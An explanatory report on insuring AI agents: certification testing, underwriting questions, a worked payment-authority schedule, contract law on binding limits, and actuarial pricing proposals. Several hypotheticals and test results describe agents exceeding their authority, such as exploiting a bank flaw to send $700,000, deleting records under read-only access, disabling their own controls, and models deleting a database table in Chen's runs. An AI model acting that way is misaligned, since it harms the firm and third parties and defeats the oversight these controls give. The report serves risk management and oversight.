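The "should" items appear to be the core of the certificate. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, myctrl.tools' April 2026 copy of the standard, marks one requirement as mandatory and labels its "should" items as core. Under that requirement, outside experts must test at least every three months whether the agent can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope.

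AIUC illustrates the process with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The firm hands over its tool settings, its transaction limits and a record of the agent's tool calls. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority, and the resulting report lists the failures, the fixes and the remaining risk. These records and test results are much better evidence than a promise that limits exist.

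AIUC-1 doesn't specify how large a transaction cap should be. A firm could meet the requirement by capping each payment at $5,000 or at $5 million, so an insurer that wants a particular limit still has to set the figure itself. Surprisingly, AIUC-1 also leaves human approval optional even for sensitive operations, while LOMA tells insurers to make it compulsory for irreversible actions by their own agents. AIUC-1 may be more lenient partly because it has to suit many kinds of agent, including some that would be useless if they had to wait for a person.

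AIUC warns that meeting a set of criteria doesn't show that a particular agent is properly controlled where it works. It recommends a fresh assessment when a firm changes an agent's permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds. AIUC writes the standard, runs tests and issues the certificate. A company that also sells the insurance has some reason to test honestly, but another insurer would have more confidence in tests run by someone else.

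### What underwriters might ask

Insurers have published little about what they ask applicants about agents' permissions, and the detailed lists of questions are proposals. Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, how the firm configures the agent's access, and who is responsible for AI risk. Zhu proposes asking what authority the firm has delegated, what controls govern the agent, what approvals it needs before acting, and which systems it may change.

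Zhu also sorts AI systems into five levels, from chatbots that only give advice to agents that control physical equipment. A second-level system can prepare a payment for a person to approve, and a third-level system can send it. An insurer could usefully start by asking for a system's level, but the levels are too coarse to replace the other questions. For example, an agent with a $5,000 cap and an agent with full access to a $2 million account are both on the third level.

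Underwriters may not yet be asking enough. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

Trout and colleagues call questionnaires slow, rigid and binary, and note that applicants often give wrong answers, by mistake or on purpose. A careful firm and a careless one would give the same answer to "Does your agent have a spending limit?" An underwriter would learn more by asking how much money the agent can send in a week without human approval, and who enforces that limit.

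Cyber insurers have replaced some questionnaires with automated external scans that assess an applicant's security within minutes. Trout and colleagues recommend similar tools for AI. But an external scan can't detect a bank's payment cap, so the insurer would need the bank or the cloud provider to share the agent's settings, with the policyholder's consent.

### A schedule of authority for a payments agent

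Consider a furniture maker that pays its 400 suppliers $30 million a year. It receives 12,000 invoices. Of these, 11,400 are for less than $10,000 and average $1,200, while the other 600 average $27,200. The firm wants an AI agent to pay them, and its insurer asks for a schedule of authority. A first draft might look like this:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Pay invoices in dollars from one account, with no loans, overdrafts or other transfers |
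| Recipients | The 400 suppliers on a list at the bank, which only employees can change, after a call-back check |
| Each payment | Under $10,000 without approval |
| Each supplier | $15,000 in any five working days without approval |
| All payments | $80,000 a day, and $300,000 in any five working days, without approval |
| Human approval | One employee from $10,000 to $50,000, and two employees above that |
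| Credentials | The agent's own bank login, valid for eight hours |
| Account balance | At most $700,000, which an employee tops up once a week |
| Stopping | The bank suspends the agent after three rejected payments in an hour, and two named employees can suspend it at any time |
| Records | The bank's own log, which an employee who cannot approve payments checks every five working days |
| Changes | Two employees must agree, and the firm must tell the insurer first |

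The draft allows the firm to carry on its ordinary business. Invoices under $10,000 total about $55,000 a day, well below the daily cap, and the firm's total payments average $600,000 a week, which is within the account balance.

It also leaves room for losses. The next table gives the most the firm could lose between one weekly check and the next, before it recovers anything:

| What goes wrong | Maximum loss |
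|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong suppliers on the list | $300,000 |
| One supplier sends false invoices that need no approval | $15,000 |
| One employee approves a false invoice | $50,000 per invoice |
| Two employees approve a false invoice, or the bank's limits fail | $700,000 |

The firm may recover much of the first loss because the money would go to companies it deals with regularly. If it recovers 90%, it loses $30,000. The account balance is the most important number in the schedule because it limits the loss in the last row, even if the agent breaks every other rule and the employees approve everything, as long as the agent cannot reach the firm's other accounts.

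Like the wholesaler's rules, the schedule does nothing about bills the agent fails to pay, and it puts no dollar limit on the harm from leaked invoices. If the firm breaks the schedule, the wording of the policy determines what happens to a claim.

### Will employees really check?

People who approve the same kind of request all day may stop reading the requests. Pillar Security's *No action authorization policy defined* gives the example of an agent that uses tools 200 times in 30 minutes with no individual checks. If a person had to approve each use, they would get a request every nine seconds, and hardly anyone could review requests properly at that rate.

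Pillar Security therefore advises firms to list the high-risk actions that always need approval or that software always blocks, and to let automated checks handle routine ones. The furniture maker's schedule follows this approach. The company's employees review about 600 invoices a year, or two or three per working day, which leaves time to compare each one with the order.

An insurer can also look for signs that approval has become a formality. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how often employees override an agent. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because a firm whose employees have never rejected anything may just have a good agent. Planted forgeries would be a better test. If employees catch 18 out of 20, the insurer has decent evidence that they are reading what they approve, although with so few tests the true detection rate could still be about 70%.

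Trout and colleagues warn that a procedure for passing decisions to a human may work in isolation but fail under prolonged manipulation. An insurer therefore shouldn't treat even a good reviewer's approval as a substitute for a hard cap on the total.

### Can small permitted payments add up?

An agent can cause a large loss without breaking a limit. Under the furniture maker's draft, a dishonest supplier could send false invoices for $15,000 every week. If the employee who checks the bank's log confirms only that each payment matches an invoice, the fraud could continue for 50 weeks and cost $750,000, more than the account ever holds at one time.

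The firm could close most of this gap by adding a yearly cap for each supplier, set at 120% of what it paid that supplier the year before. The average supplier receives about $34,000 a year in payments too small to need approval, so it could collect at most about $41,000 before an employee had to review the payments. The firm could also require a delivery record for every invoice. This would stop invoices for goods that never arrived, but services such as cleaning or repairs leave less evidence.

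Caps can fail in a similar way when a firm runs several agents. Ten agents that can each send $80,000 a day can together send $800,000, so the bank should apply the cap to the account rather than to each agent. Small losses of data can also add up, as when an agent sends 1,000 ordinary emails that each reveal one customer's address. AIUC recommends that firms monitor the sequence and consequences of an agent's actions as well as its final output. Such monitoring is harder than enforcing a cap because it requires recognising a pattern.

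### Do limits remove the value of automation?

Phil Dawson, head of AI policy at the insurer Armilla, told TPI Media Group that the "whole intent" of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". If he is right, a firm that has to approve its AI agent's decisions loses much of the benefit of using one.

The answer depends on how a firm's risk is spread across its actions. In the furniture maker's case, 5% of the invoices account for 54% of the money. At ten minutes per invoice, reviewing those 600 takes 100 hours a year. Reviewing all 12,000 would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The firm can have people review more than half of its spending in 5% of the time it would take to review everything. These figures are invented, but many firms have a few large bills and a great many small ones.

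Limits may also allow a firm to automate more. According to another survey in the report by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. A finance director who would never give an agent access to the firm's whole account might give it access to a separate account holding $700,000.

The argument is weaker for agents that are valuable because they act quickly. An agent that defends a computer network may have only seconds to block an attack, and one that trades shares may lose the opportunity while it waits for approval. A coding agent falls in between, since it can work freely on a test copy and ask for approval only when its changes go live. For the fastest agents, an insurer would have to rely on caps, narrow credentials and automatic stops, and cover the losses those limits still allow.

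## How does an insurance contract make a limit binding?

Suppose the furniture maker's insurer accepts the schedule of authority and wants the firm to keep to it. Insurers in Britain and the United States can generally make such limits a term of cover. But if the firm breaks the rule about human approval, it can lose its whole policy, a single claim or just a discount, depending on how the insurer wrote the rule.

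| Form | Example | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the application | "An employee approves every payment of $10,000 or more" | If the statement was false, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy from its first day |
| Warranty | The firm promises to keep the approval rule on | In Britain, cover stops until the firm fixes the breach, while American states differ |
| Condition precedent | The insurer pays a claim only if the rule was on | The insurer can refuse the claim, but the policy continues |
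| Exclusion | No cover for payments of $10,000 or more that nobody approved | The firm bears those losses and keeps its other cover |
| Lower sublimit | At most $50,000 for payments that nobody approved | The insurer pays, but less |
| Premium discount | 10% off while the rule is on | The firm may lose the discount but keeps its cover |
| Right to inspect or cancel | The insurer may check the bank's settings | The insurer can end future cover but still owes for earlier losses |

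A statement in the application is a poor way to control an AI agent over a whole year, because it describes the firm only on the day of the application. If the approval rule was in force that day and a manager switched it off three months later, the statement was still true. The UK Parliament's *Insurance Act 2015* gives the insurer a remedy for a false statement if the insurer can show that it would have refused the cover, or offered different terms, had it known the truth. The firm can't excuse a false statement by saying that its directors never looked at the agent's settings, because the Act treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable search would have revealed.

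The Act also stops British insurers from turning the answers on an application into warranties by declaring them the "basis of the contract". An insurer that wants a continuing promise has to write one into the policy.

Breaching a condition precedent has less drastic effects than rescission, which cancels the policy from the start. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the insurer can decline the claim while the contract remains in force for future ones. If a court decides that the term is only an ordinary condition, the insurer has to pay the claim and can sue only for damages, which are usually small. Insurers can't avoid this by labelling every term a condition precedent, because a court may disregard a label that doesn't suit the term.

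A discount is gentler still, and may be too weak to change what the firm does. If the furniture maker would save $3,000 a year in staff time by dropping human approval and lose a $600 discount, it has a reason to drop the approval.

The right to cancel also depends on local law. One ground for cancellation under New York Insurance Law Section 3426 is a breach of a policy condition that substantially and materially increases the hazard. An insurer that discovers a breach also has to act on it. In Britain, a firm can keep its cover if the insurer has waived the breach, so an insurer that saw the approval rule had been switched off and did nothing might have trouble relying on the breach later.

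### A $4,000 payment with the approval rule off

The furniture maker's policy requires an employee to approve any payment of $10,000 or more. A manager switches the rule off during a busy week. The agent then pays $4,000 to the wrong supplier, which refuses to return it, and the firm claims on its insurance. Leaving aside the deductible, should the insurer pay?

If the rule is a warranty under British law, section 10 of the Act at first seems to defeat the furniture maker's claim, because the loss happened during the breach. The section removes the insurer's liability for losses that occur after a breach and before the policyholder has fixed it. This is milder than the old rule, under which a breach ended the insurer's liability for good.

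Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* probably means the insurer must still pay this claim. The section applies to a term that tends to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer can't rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The rule didn't require anyone to approve a $4,000 payment, so switching it off didn't increase the risk of this loss. In a similar example from the government's explanatory notes to the Act, a homeowner fits the wrong window lock and the house then floods, and the insurer should pay for the flood.

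The furniture maker could still lose if the two events were connected. Suppose the agent had confused the same suppliers a week earlier, on a $15,000 payment. An employee reviewing that payment might have noticed the mistake and corrected the supplier's details, so the $4,000 would have gone to the right company. The firm would struggle to prove that the breach could not have increased the risk.

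Section 11 doesn't apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, so the insurer could also argue that the human approval requirement is such a term. According to the explanatory notes, this exception should cover, for example, a ban on using a vehicle commercially. An insurer would have a better case if its policy covered only "an agent that prepares payments for employees to approve", because an agent that pays by itself is arguably a different risk. It would have a weaker case for a $10,000 approval threshold on an agent that already makes most payments alone. The insurance law scholar Gurses (2018) considers deciding which terms fall under section 11 to be the central issue.

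A British business insurer can also contract out of sections 10 and 11 if it words the harsher term clearly and takes sufficient steps to draw it to the firm's attention before the contract begins. The insurer could then refuse the $4,000 claim merely because the approval rule was off.

Nebraska gives policyholders firmer protection. Under the Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Policies; misrepresentations; warranties; conditions; effect* (2023), a breach of a warranty or condition defeats a claim only if the breach exists at the time of the loss and contributes to the loss, whatever the policy's terms. The approval rule was off when the agent made the payment, but that did not contribute to the loss, so the insurer has to pay.

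Other states make it easier for an insurer to refuse a claim. The Revised Code of Washington's *Breach of warranty prior to loss* (1947) requires only that the breach exist at the time of the loss, and the Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Intervening breach* (1958) also requires it to be material. New York's rule (New York State Senate) requires that the breach materially increase the risk of a loss that the policy covers. A New York insurer might therefore refuse even the $4,000 claim by arguing that the firm had exposed itself to much larger losses.

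The next table compares three losses. It assumes that the approval rule is a warranty, that the policy lets the insurer refuse claims after a breach, and that a British insurer has not contracted out of the Act.

| Loss | Britain | Nebraska | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 payment with the rule off | Insurer pays if the firm proves the breach could not have increased the risk | Insurer pays | Insurer can refuse |
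| $12,000 payment with the rule off, which an employee would have approved anyway | Insurer can probably refuse | Insurer probably pays | Insurer can refuse |
| $12,000 payment a month after the firm switched the rule back on | Insurer pays, unless the loss is attributable to something that happened during the breach | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |

The second row differs because the British test does not depend on what caused the loss. According to the explanatory notes, an insurer can rely on a breach that could have increased the risk, even if the breach did not contribute to the loss. In Nebraska, the firm can argue that the missing approval made no difference because the employee would have made the same mistake as the agent.

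An insurer can sometimes avoid these rules by using an exclusion. If the furniture maker's policy excludes unapproved payments of $10,000 or more, the exclusion doesn't apply to the $4,000 loss, and the insurer pays. If the policy excludes every loss that happens while the approval rule is off, the result depends on the jurisdiction. Section 11 can apply to exclusions, so the British firm still has a good case. Nebraska's courts have held that an exclusion is neither a warranty nor a condition, and that the insurer need not show any link between an excluded circumstance and an accident. An exclusion could therefore defeat the Nebraska firm's claim even though a warranty with almost the same wording would not.

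### Two disputes over promised security controls

No court has yet ruled on a policy term that limits an AI agent's authority. The closest disputes concern cyber policies, where insurers accused firms of breaking promises to take security precautions.

Cottage Health, a hospital group in California, bought a policy that began in October 2013 and covered privacy claims up to $10 million. In its application it answered "yes" when asked whether it replaced factory default settings, checked for security updates at least weekly, and installed them within 30 days. Between October and December 2013, the medical records of about 32,500 patients were open to anyone on the internet. Patients sued, and the case settled for $4.125 million.

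In its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), the insurer, Columbia Casualty Company, alleged that a default setting had allowed anonymous access to the server since its operating system was installed, and that some software was too old to receive updates. The complaint gives only the insurer's side.

The policy tied cover to Cottage's promise in three ways. A false statement in the application could void the policy, Cottage had to maintain the promised controls as a condition precedent to cover, and an exclusion removed cover for losses connected with any failure to "continuously implement" them. Columbia still paid the settlement, plus more than $168,000 in legal costs and more than $860,000 for responding to the breach, but reserved its right to recover all of it from Cottage.

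Columbia then struggled to get a decision. A federal court dismissed its first suit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first. Business Insurance (2015) notes that the ruling did not address whether the exclusion was acceptable. Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016. Sistrunk (2017) reports in *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* that the court paused that case because of a parallel one in state court. According to Mealey's (2017), Columbia was still appealing the pause in September 2017, nearly four years after the breach.

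Travelers got out of its policy much faster. In spring 2022 it sold a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer. The policy provided $1 million of cover, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). ICS had stated that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for administrators and other users with special access. Criminals had broken into ICS's systems in 2020 with an administrator's username and password.

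Ransomware hit ICS again in May 2022, a month after its Travelers policy began. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had protected only its firewall with multi-factor authentication. Travelers sued in July and asked the court to rescind the policy.

About seven weeks later, both sides asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that they agreed no cover would be available "to any person or entity". The speed suggests ICS did not expect to win, but it may also have wanted to avoid legal costs. Because the companies settled, the case is weak evidence of what a judge would decide.

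An insurer of AI agents could avoid some of these arguments with more precise wording. For example, it could ask whether a company's bank rejects unapproved payments of $10,000 or more, which has a clear yes-or-no answer. The answer to "Do you replace factory default settings?" is open to dispute when a company replaces most of them.

### Should insurance cover an agent that exceeds its authority?

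An insurer might want a simpler rule that ends cover whenever the agent exceeds its authority. This would protect the insurer from the losses that are hardest to estimate and make the policy cheaper. The firm would still be covered for mistakes within the limits, such as paying the wrong supplier $4,000.

But firms also buy insurance to cover losses when the limits fail. Suppose the furniture maker keeps every safeguard on, as it promised, but its agent exploits a flaw in the bank's software and sends away all $700,000 in the account. The insurer would pay nothing because the payments were unauthorised. The insurance would therefore be less likely to cover an agent's failures as they became more serious.

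Such an exclusion can also leave victims unpaid. If an accounting firm's agent is authorised only to read clients' records but finds a way to delete them, the deletion is outside its authority, so the exclusion applies. A client who lost $600,000 could win in court and still receive little if the firm has few assets. Some victims could claim on their own insurance. Stewarts notes that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access to the victim's systems whether the intruder is a person or software. A victim without such a policy would bear the loss.

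Removing the exclusion may not be enough, because many liability policies also exclude the policyholder's intentional acts. An insurer could argue that an agent that hacked another company did so deliberately. Stewarts argues that such an act shouldn't automatically count as intentional wrongdoing by the policyholder, since intent is a human state of mind. It expects that whether it does will depend on the instructions and supervision that people gave the agent. The policy could settle the point by stating that only the intent of named managers counts.

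#### Cover the agent's excess but require the control

A better policy would cover losses when the agent gets past a limit, on the condition that the firm kept the limit in force. The furniture maker would be covered for the software flaw, but could lose that cover if a director had switched off the approval rule to save time.

Cottage's policy already made a similar distinction. Its exclusion did not apply if an "insured person" got around a control negligently, or intentionally but without the organisation's permission. An AI agent is probably not an insured person, so an insurer that wanted to cover a firm whose agent disables its own controls would have to add the agent to the exception.

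The policy should also specify what happens if a control fails without anyone noticing. It could give the firm one working day to repair the control after learning of the failure. Without such a term, the firm might lose its cover because of an outage at the bank.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The report could show who or what disabled the control, but a small firm may struggle to afford one unless the policy pays for it.

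#### Pay the victim and recover from the policyholder

When the firm itself breaks the condition, the insurer can pay the victim first and then recover the money from the firm. The victim doesn't have to wait for the insurer and firm to settle their dispute, and the firm still has a reason to keep the control on. Columbia tried this when it funded Cottage's settlement and then sued for reimbursement. But Columbia paid by choice, and a policy that only reserves the insurer's right to recover doesn't oblige the insurer to pay the victim first.

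The furniture maker's policy could combine both solutions:

| What happened | The firm's own loss | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets past a working control | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |
| An employee switches off the control without permission | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |
| Management switches off the control, and this contributes to the loss | Insurer refuses | Insurer pays the victim and recovers from the firm |

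The last entry is expensive if many firms cannot repay the insurer. Suppose management has switched off a control in one out of ten liability claims, each claim costs $1 million, and the insurer recovers 30% of what it pays in those cases. It then bears $700,000 of each such claim, which adds an average of $70,000 per claim across all ten. An insurer that refuses these claims pays an average of $900,000 per claim, so covering them raises costs by about 8%, before legal fees. Careful firms would pay part of that increase through their premiums.

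If a firm has too few assets to repay the insurer, the insurer would do better to have the bank enforce the limit in a way that the firm's managers cannot switch off without the insurer's consent.

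## Can a limit on authority be turned into a price?

If the furniture maker's bank enforces the approval rule, the firm will expect a lower premium, but insurers lack the claims data to work out a discount. Two research proposals from 2026 try to calculate a price from the agent's actions instead. Xu and colleagues estimate the loss from each task an agent performs. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget and charges each consequential action against it.

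### Pricing one task at a time

Xu and colleagues price one task for one customer, using a record of what the agent did. They don't set a single price for each AI model, because the same command can be harmless in a test database and very expensive in a bank's accounts. For each task, the insurer's expected payment is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

and the premium is

P = (1 + θ) × L + λ × CVaR95

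| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that the task leads to a claim |
| v | Discount between 0 and 1 for how clearly the records tie the loss to the agent |
| ρ | Share of the loss above the deductible that the policyholder keeps |
| S | Size of the loss, if one happens |
| D and C | Deductible and policy limit |
| E[ ] | Average over the possible sizes of loss |
| θ | Margin added to the expected payment |
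| λ | Weight given to very bad outcomes |
| CVaR95 | Average payment in the worst 5% of cases |

Suppose the furniture maker's agent is about to pay a $50,000 invoice, with a 1% chance that the whole amount goes astray. The deductible is $2,000, the firm bears 10% of the remaining loss, and v is 0.9. The insurer's expected payment is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $48,000, or about $389.

The hard part is estimating p. Xu and colleagues score each action on how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly the records show its effects. They multiply the result by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. They then blend the average and the worst scores into a single number R and convert it to a probability:

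p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

In their worked example, a coding agent repairs some date-handling code and then rewrites a live database without a trial run. About $29,200 is at stake. Of the agent's ten actions, only the code edit and the database rewrite change anything. R comes to 0.29, which gives a 22% chance of a loss and an expected loss of $6,453. With θ = 0.05, λ = 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is

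1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

or 42% of the amount at stake. Even this may be too little. If 22% of such tasks cause an average loss of $29,200, the worst 5% must average at least $29,200, not $18,327. The premium would then be at least $15,600.

The same method can put a price on a safeguard. Xu and colleagues give the live database rewrite an irreversibility score of 0.9 and give 0.2 to a database insertion that the firm can roll back. If the firm made the rewrite as easy to undo as the insertion, the chance of a loss under their formulas would fall from 22% to about 7%, and the expected loss would fall to about $2,000. The safeguard would be worth roughly $4,400 on this one task. An insurer needs this kind of figure to offer a discount, but it depends on scores and constants that the researchers chose.

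### When is human review worth its cost?

Xu and colleagues recommend human review when

expected claim without review − expected claim with review ≥ cost of review

Suppose an employee's review would prevent 80% of wrong payments. On the $50,000 invoice, it would save the insurer $311 on average. The researchers assume that a financial review costs $220, so reviewing this invoice is worthwhile. On a $12,000 invoice, the saving is only $65, so the agent should pay without waiting for a review. A review breaks even on an invoice of about $36,000.

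The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of review. If an employee can check an invoice in ten minutes at a cost of $8, it falls to about $3,200. The furniture maker's $10,000 threshold lies between the two break-even points.

The rule also counts only what the insurer would pay. The firm bears the deductible and its 10% share, so it has a reason to review smaller invoices than the insurer would. If the calculation includes the whole loss, the threshold for a $220 review falls from $36,000 to $27,500.

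### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues claim that an insurer can cover an agent only if it has a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Their argument starts with a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs before prices based on an agent's recorded actions reliably beat one flat price. That number grows in proportion to d, the number of record features used to set the price.

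A defined role puts a ceiling on d, whereas an unrestricted agent has none. The ceiling is the number of features per action multiplied by the largest number of actions in a task. With 10 features and 50 actions, d is at most 500. If the firm gives the agent more tools and longer tasks, with 40 features and 500 actions, the ceiling rises to 20,000 and the insurer may need 40 times as many past tasks.

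This supports narrow roles, but the theorem gives only a sufficient number of records, and an insurer might need fewer. Xu and colleagues accept that predicting an unrestricted agent's losses may be possible, but their objection to the contract remains. If an insurer compressed the agent's varied activities into a few statistical categories, a customer could not tell which activities the premium covered, and a claims adjuster could not check why a task fell into one category rather than another.

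The theorem also assumes that tasks are independent and that the pattern of losses stays the same, which may not hold after a model update.

### Do the results hold outside the researchers' own rules?

Each of Xu and colleagues' tests relied partly on rules that the researchers wrote themselves.

| Test | Result | What came from the researchers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 synthetic tasks | Average pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569 | The customers, the agents' actions and the losses |
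| Expert check of 300 coding records | The reviewer accepted 295 labels unchanged | The suggested labels |
| 1,000 real coding records | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% | The dollar losses and the benefit of review |
| 5,000 real coding records | The method ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one 64% of the time | The risk score, but not the failures |

The fall in pricing error is the least informative of these results. The researchers gave each synthetic task a true probability of failure, then generated the agent's actions from that probability with a little random noise. A method that uses the actions to estimate risk is therefore working from a slightly noisy version of the true probability. The $17,700 error comes from charging every customer the same price, although the average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 for one type of customer to $250,000 for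 another. An insurer could remove some of that error by asking what business the customer is in.

With a flat price in the test, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The safer customers then left in the simulation, an effect known as adverse selection.

The expert check was weaker than it sounds because the second expert reviewed a sheet with the labels already filled in, and people tend to accept suggested answers. Even so, the expert fully endorsed the explanation of the loss in only 53.7% of the records and partly endorsed it in the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the check could not confirm the dollar amounts.

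The 72% fall in tail loss comes from sending the riskiest tasks to review. The method reviewed 18.8% of tasks and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to $3,069. A simpler rule that triggered review whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool reviewed 25.7% of tasks and left that average at $5,018. This is evidence that selective approval can reduce losses more than a blanket rule while requiring fewer reviews. But the same rules determined both which tasks were dangerous and how much money review saved, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

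The test on 5,000 records is more independent because it checked the method against real failures to complete a task. The 64% success rate is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and a failed coding task may not cause an insurable loss.

The premium formula also performed poorly in simulation. With λ at 0.3, the value in the database example, premiums covered claims and expenses in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising λ to 1.0 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. A real insurer could draw on capital in a bad period, so it would not fail every time premiums fell short.

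With λ at 1.0, selective review raised the share of synthetic tasks worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%. On the real coding records, the share rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%.

### Giving an agent a budget for risk

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) compares each action with a safer alternative specified in advance in the contract. For a payment, the alternative might be to save a draft for approval. The charge is the extra risk of paying now instead.

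Chen mainly measures risk with a formula that gives large losses extra weight:

risk = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γ × loss)]

A higher γ means more caution. A payment with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $100, but with γ = 0.0003 its risk is about $580. The insurer sets aside a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of the extra risk, and the action goes ahead only if the remaining budget can cover the reserve.

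Suppose an agent has a $10,000 budget and proposes three actions:

| Action | Reserve | Budget before | What happens | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,000 | $10,000 | It goes ahead | $6,000 |
| Second | $5,000 | $6,000 | It goes ahead | $1,000 |
| Third | $3,000 | $1,000 | The agent takes the safer alternative or a human decides | $1,000 |

The agent does not get the first $9,000 back even if those two actions cause no loss. The order of the actions also matters. If the $3,000 action had come first and the $4,000 action second, both would have gone ahead and the $5,000 action would have had to wait.

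The furniture maker's daily payment cap counts every dollar equally. Under Chen's system, however, a $5,000 payment to a supplier who would return it might use little of the budget, while deleting a database could use all of it.

Chen sorts actions into seven classes, which determine the safer alternative:

| Class | Example | If the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | No reserve needed |
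| Add information | Save an internal note | No reserve needed |
| Change information | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destroy information | Delete a table | Record the proposal without carrying it out |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | No reserve needed |
| Large payment | Issue a large refund | Draft it for human approval |
| Commitment to an outsider | Email a customer | Pass it to a human |

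The contract fixes the threshold between small and large payments, and a bigger budget doesn't change it. An action that fits several classes goes in the outsider class if it binds someone outside the firm, because the firm can't cancel such a commitment alone.

The budget does not account for possible losses from the three classes without a reserve. For example, reading a customer list uses none of the budget, but a leak of that list could be expensive. Chen proposes a separate budget for reading but leaves pricing privacy to later work.

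### What the budget guarantees

Chen's coverage guarantee rests on two assumptions. First, for each action s that goes ahead, the chance that its extra loss exceeds its reserve is at most α_s, given everything that has happened so far. Second, the α_s values add up to at most α across all actions. If both hold, then with probability at least 1 − α, total extra losses never exceed total reserves, and so never exceed the budget that limits those reserves.

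If an agent takes 100 actions and each has at most a 0.05% chance of exceeding its reserve, the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. The agent in the example would then have at least a 95% chance of keeping its extra losses within $10,000. This holds even if one mistake makes another more likely, because adding the chances doesn't require the actions to be independent.

The first assumption is very hard to meet, because an insurer would need to know the 99.95th percentile of loss for each action, and it has the least data on rare losses. Chen had not yet checked this assumption against separate test data. The guarantee also does not limit the size of the loss in the remaining 5% of cases.

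### Why the capital needed varies 22-fold

Chen tested the system in four settings and measured the smallest budget that would allow half of the agent's consequential activity, counting more serious actions more heavily. The last column compares that budget with the average reserve needed to allow everything.

| Setting | Evidence | Budget needed, in reserve units | Share of the average full reserve |
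|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulation of five scenarios | 289 | 56% |
| Online shop | 30 published agent records | 576 | 144% |
| Airline service | 30 published agent records | 1,014 | 98% |
| Database work | 360 replayed agent runs | 6,457 | 67% |

The database setting needs about 22 times as much capital as the refund setting. Chen plausibly attributes the ordering to how hard the worst actions in each setting are to reverse. But the last column varies less than threefold, so most of the spread comes from the size of the reserves Chen's model assigns. One part of the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, but the paper also reports that a budget of 8,000 allowed 55% of activity, which fits the lower figure better.

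The reserves are also large compared with the losses in the tests. In one test on a live database, deleting a table required a reserve of about $6,360, although the assumed loss was $1,350. An insurer that held nearly five times the assumed loss would be safe, but its customers would pay for the idle capital.

Chen also ran three AI models on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which is unsurprising because the harmful actions needed much larger reserves. With a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted the table in all five of their runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest an insurer should ask which model a firm uses as well as what the firm lets it do.

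### Clauses against splitting and misreporting

If an insurer priced each small action separately, a firm could pay less by splitting a large action into small ones. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes that the contract add related actions together. In one test, the reserve for refunds and coupons is 1.5 × (total − $50), so ten $50 coupons need the same $675 reserve as a single $500 refund. The insurer calculates the reserve before the first coupon goes out. Chen extends the principle to accounts and companies under common control.

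A firm might also declare a reliable model and use a cheaper, less reliable one. Chen's remedy is a penalty of at least

gain from misreporting / probability of detection

If the firm would gain $10,000 from the switch and the insurer would detect it one time in four, the penalty must be at least $40,000. No penalty works if the insurer can never detect the switch.

### What the formulas still lack

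Neither proposal is supported by claims data. Xu and colleagues compared their categories of loss with 10,037 public cyber incidents and found that nearly all the incidents fit. That supports the categories but doesn't show how often an AI agent causes each kind of loss. They checked their dollar amounts against 31 public cases, which ranged from Air Canada's chatbot dispute to a cyberattack that cost the payments company Change Healthcare a projected $2.3 billion. Those cases vary too widely to show whether a particular agent should cost $500 or $5,000 to insure.

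No insurer has tested either formula in a real policy. Firms usually buy cover for a year, but Xu and colleagues' formula prices one task at a time. An insurer could add up the premiums for a year's expected tasks, but it would be charging for the worst case on every task. That total would be too high if the tasks are independent, because their worst cases are very unlikely to happen together.

Correlated losses cause the opposite problem. Xu and colleagues recommend policy limits, reinsurance or government support for shared model failures, but their formula gives the same premium for a loss that hits one customer as for an equal loss that hits a million customers at once.

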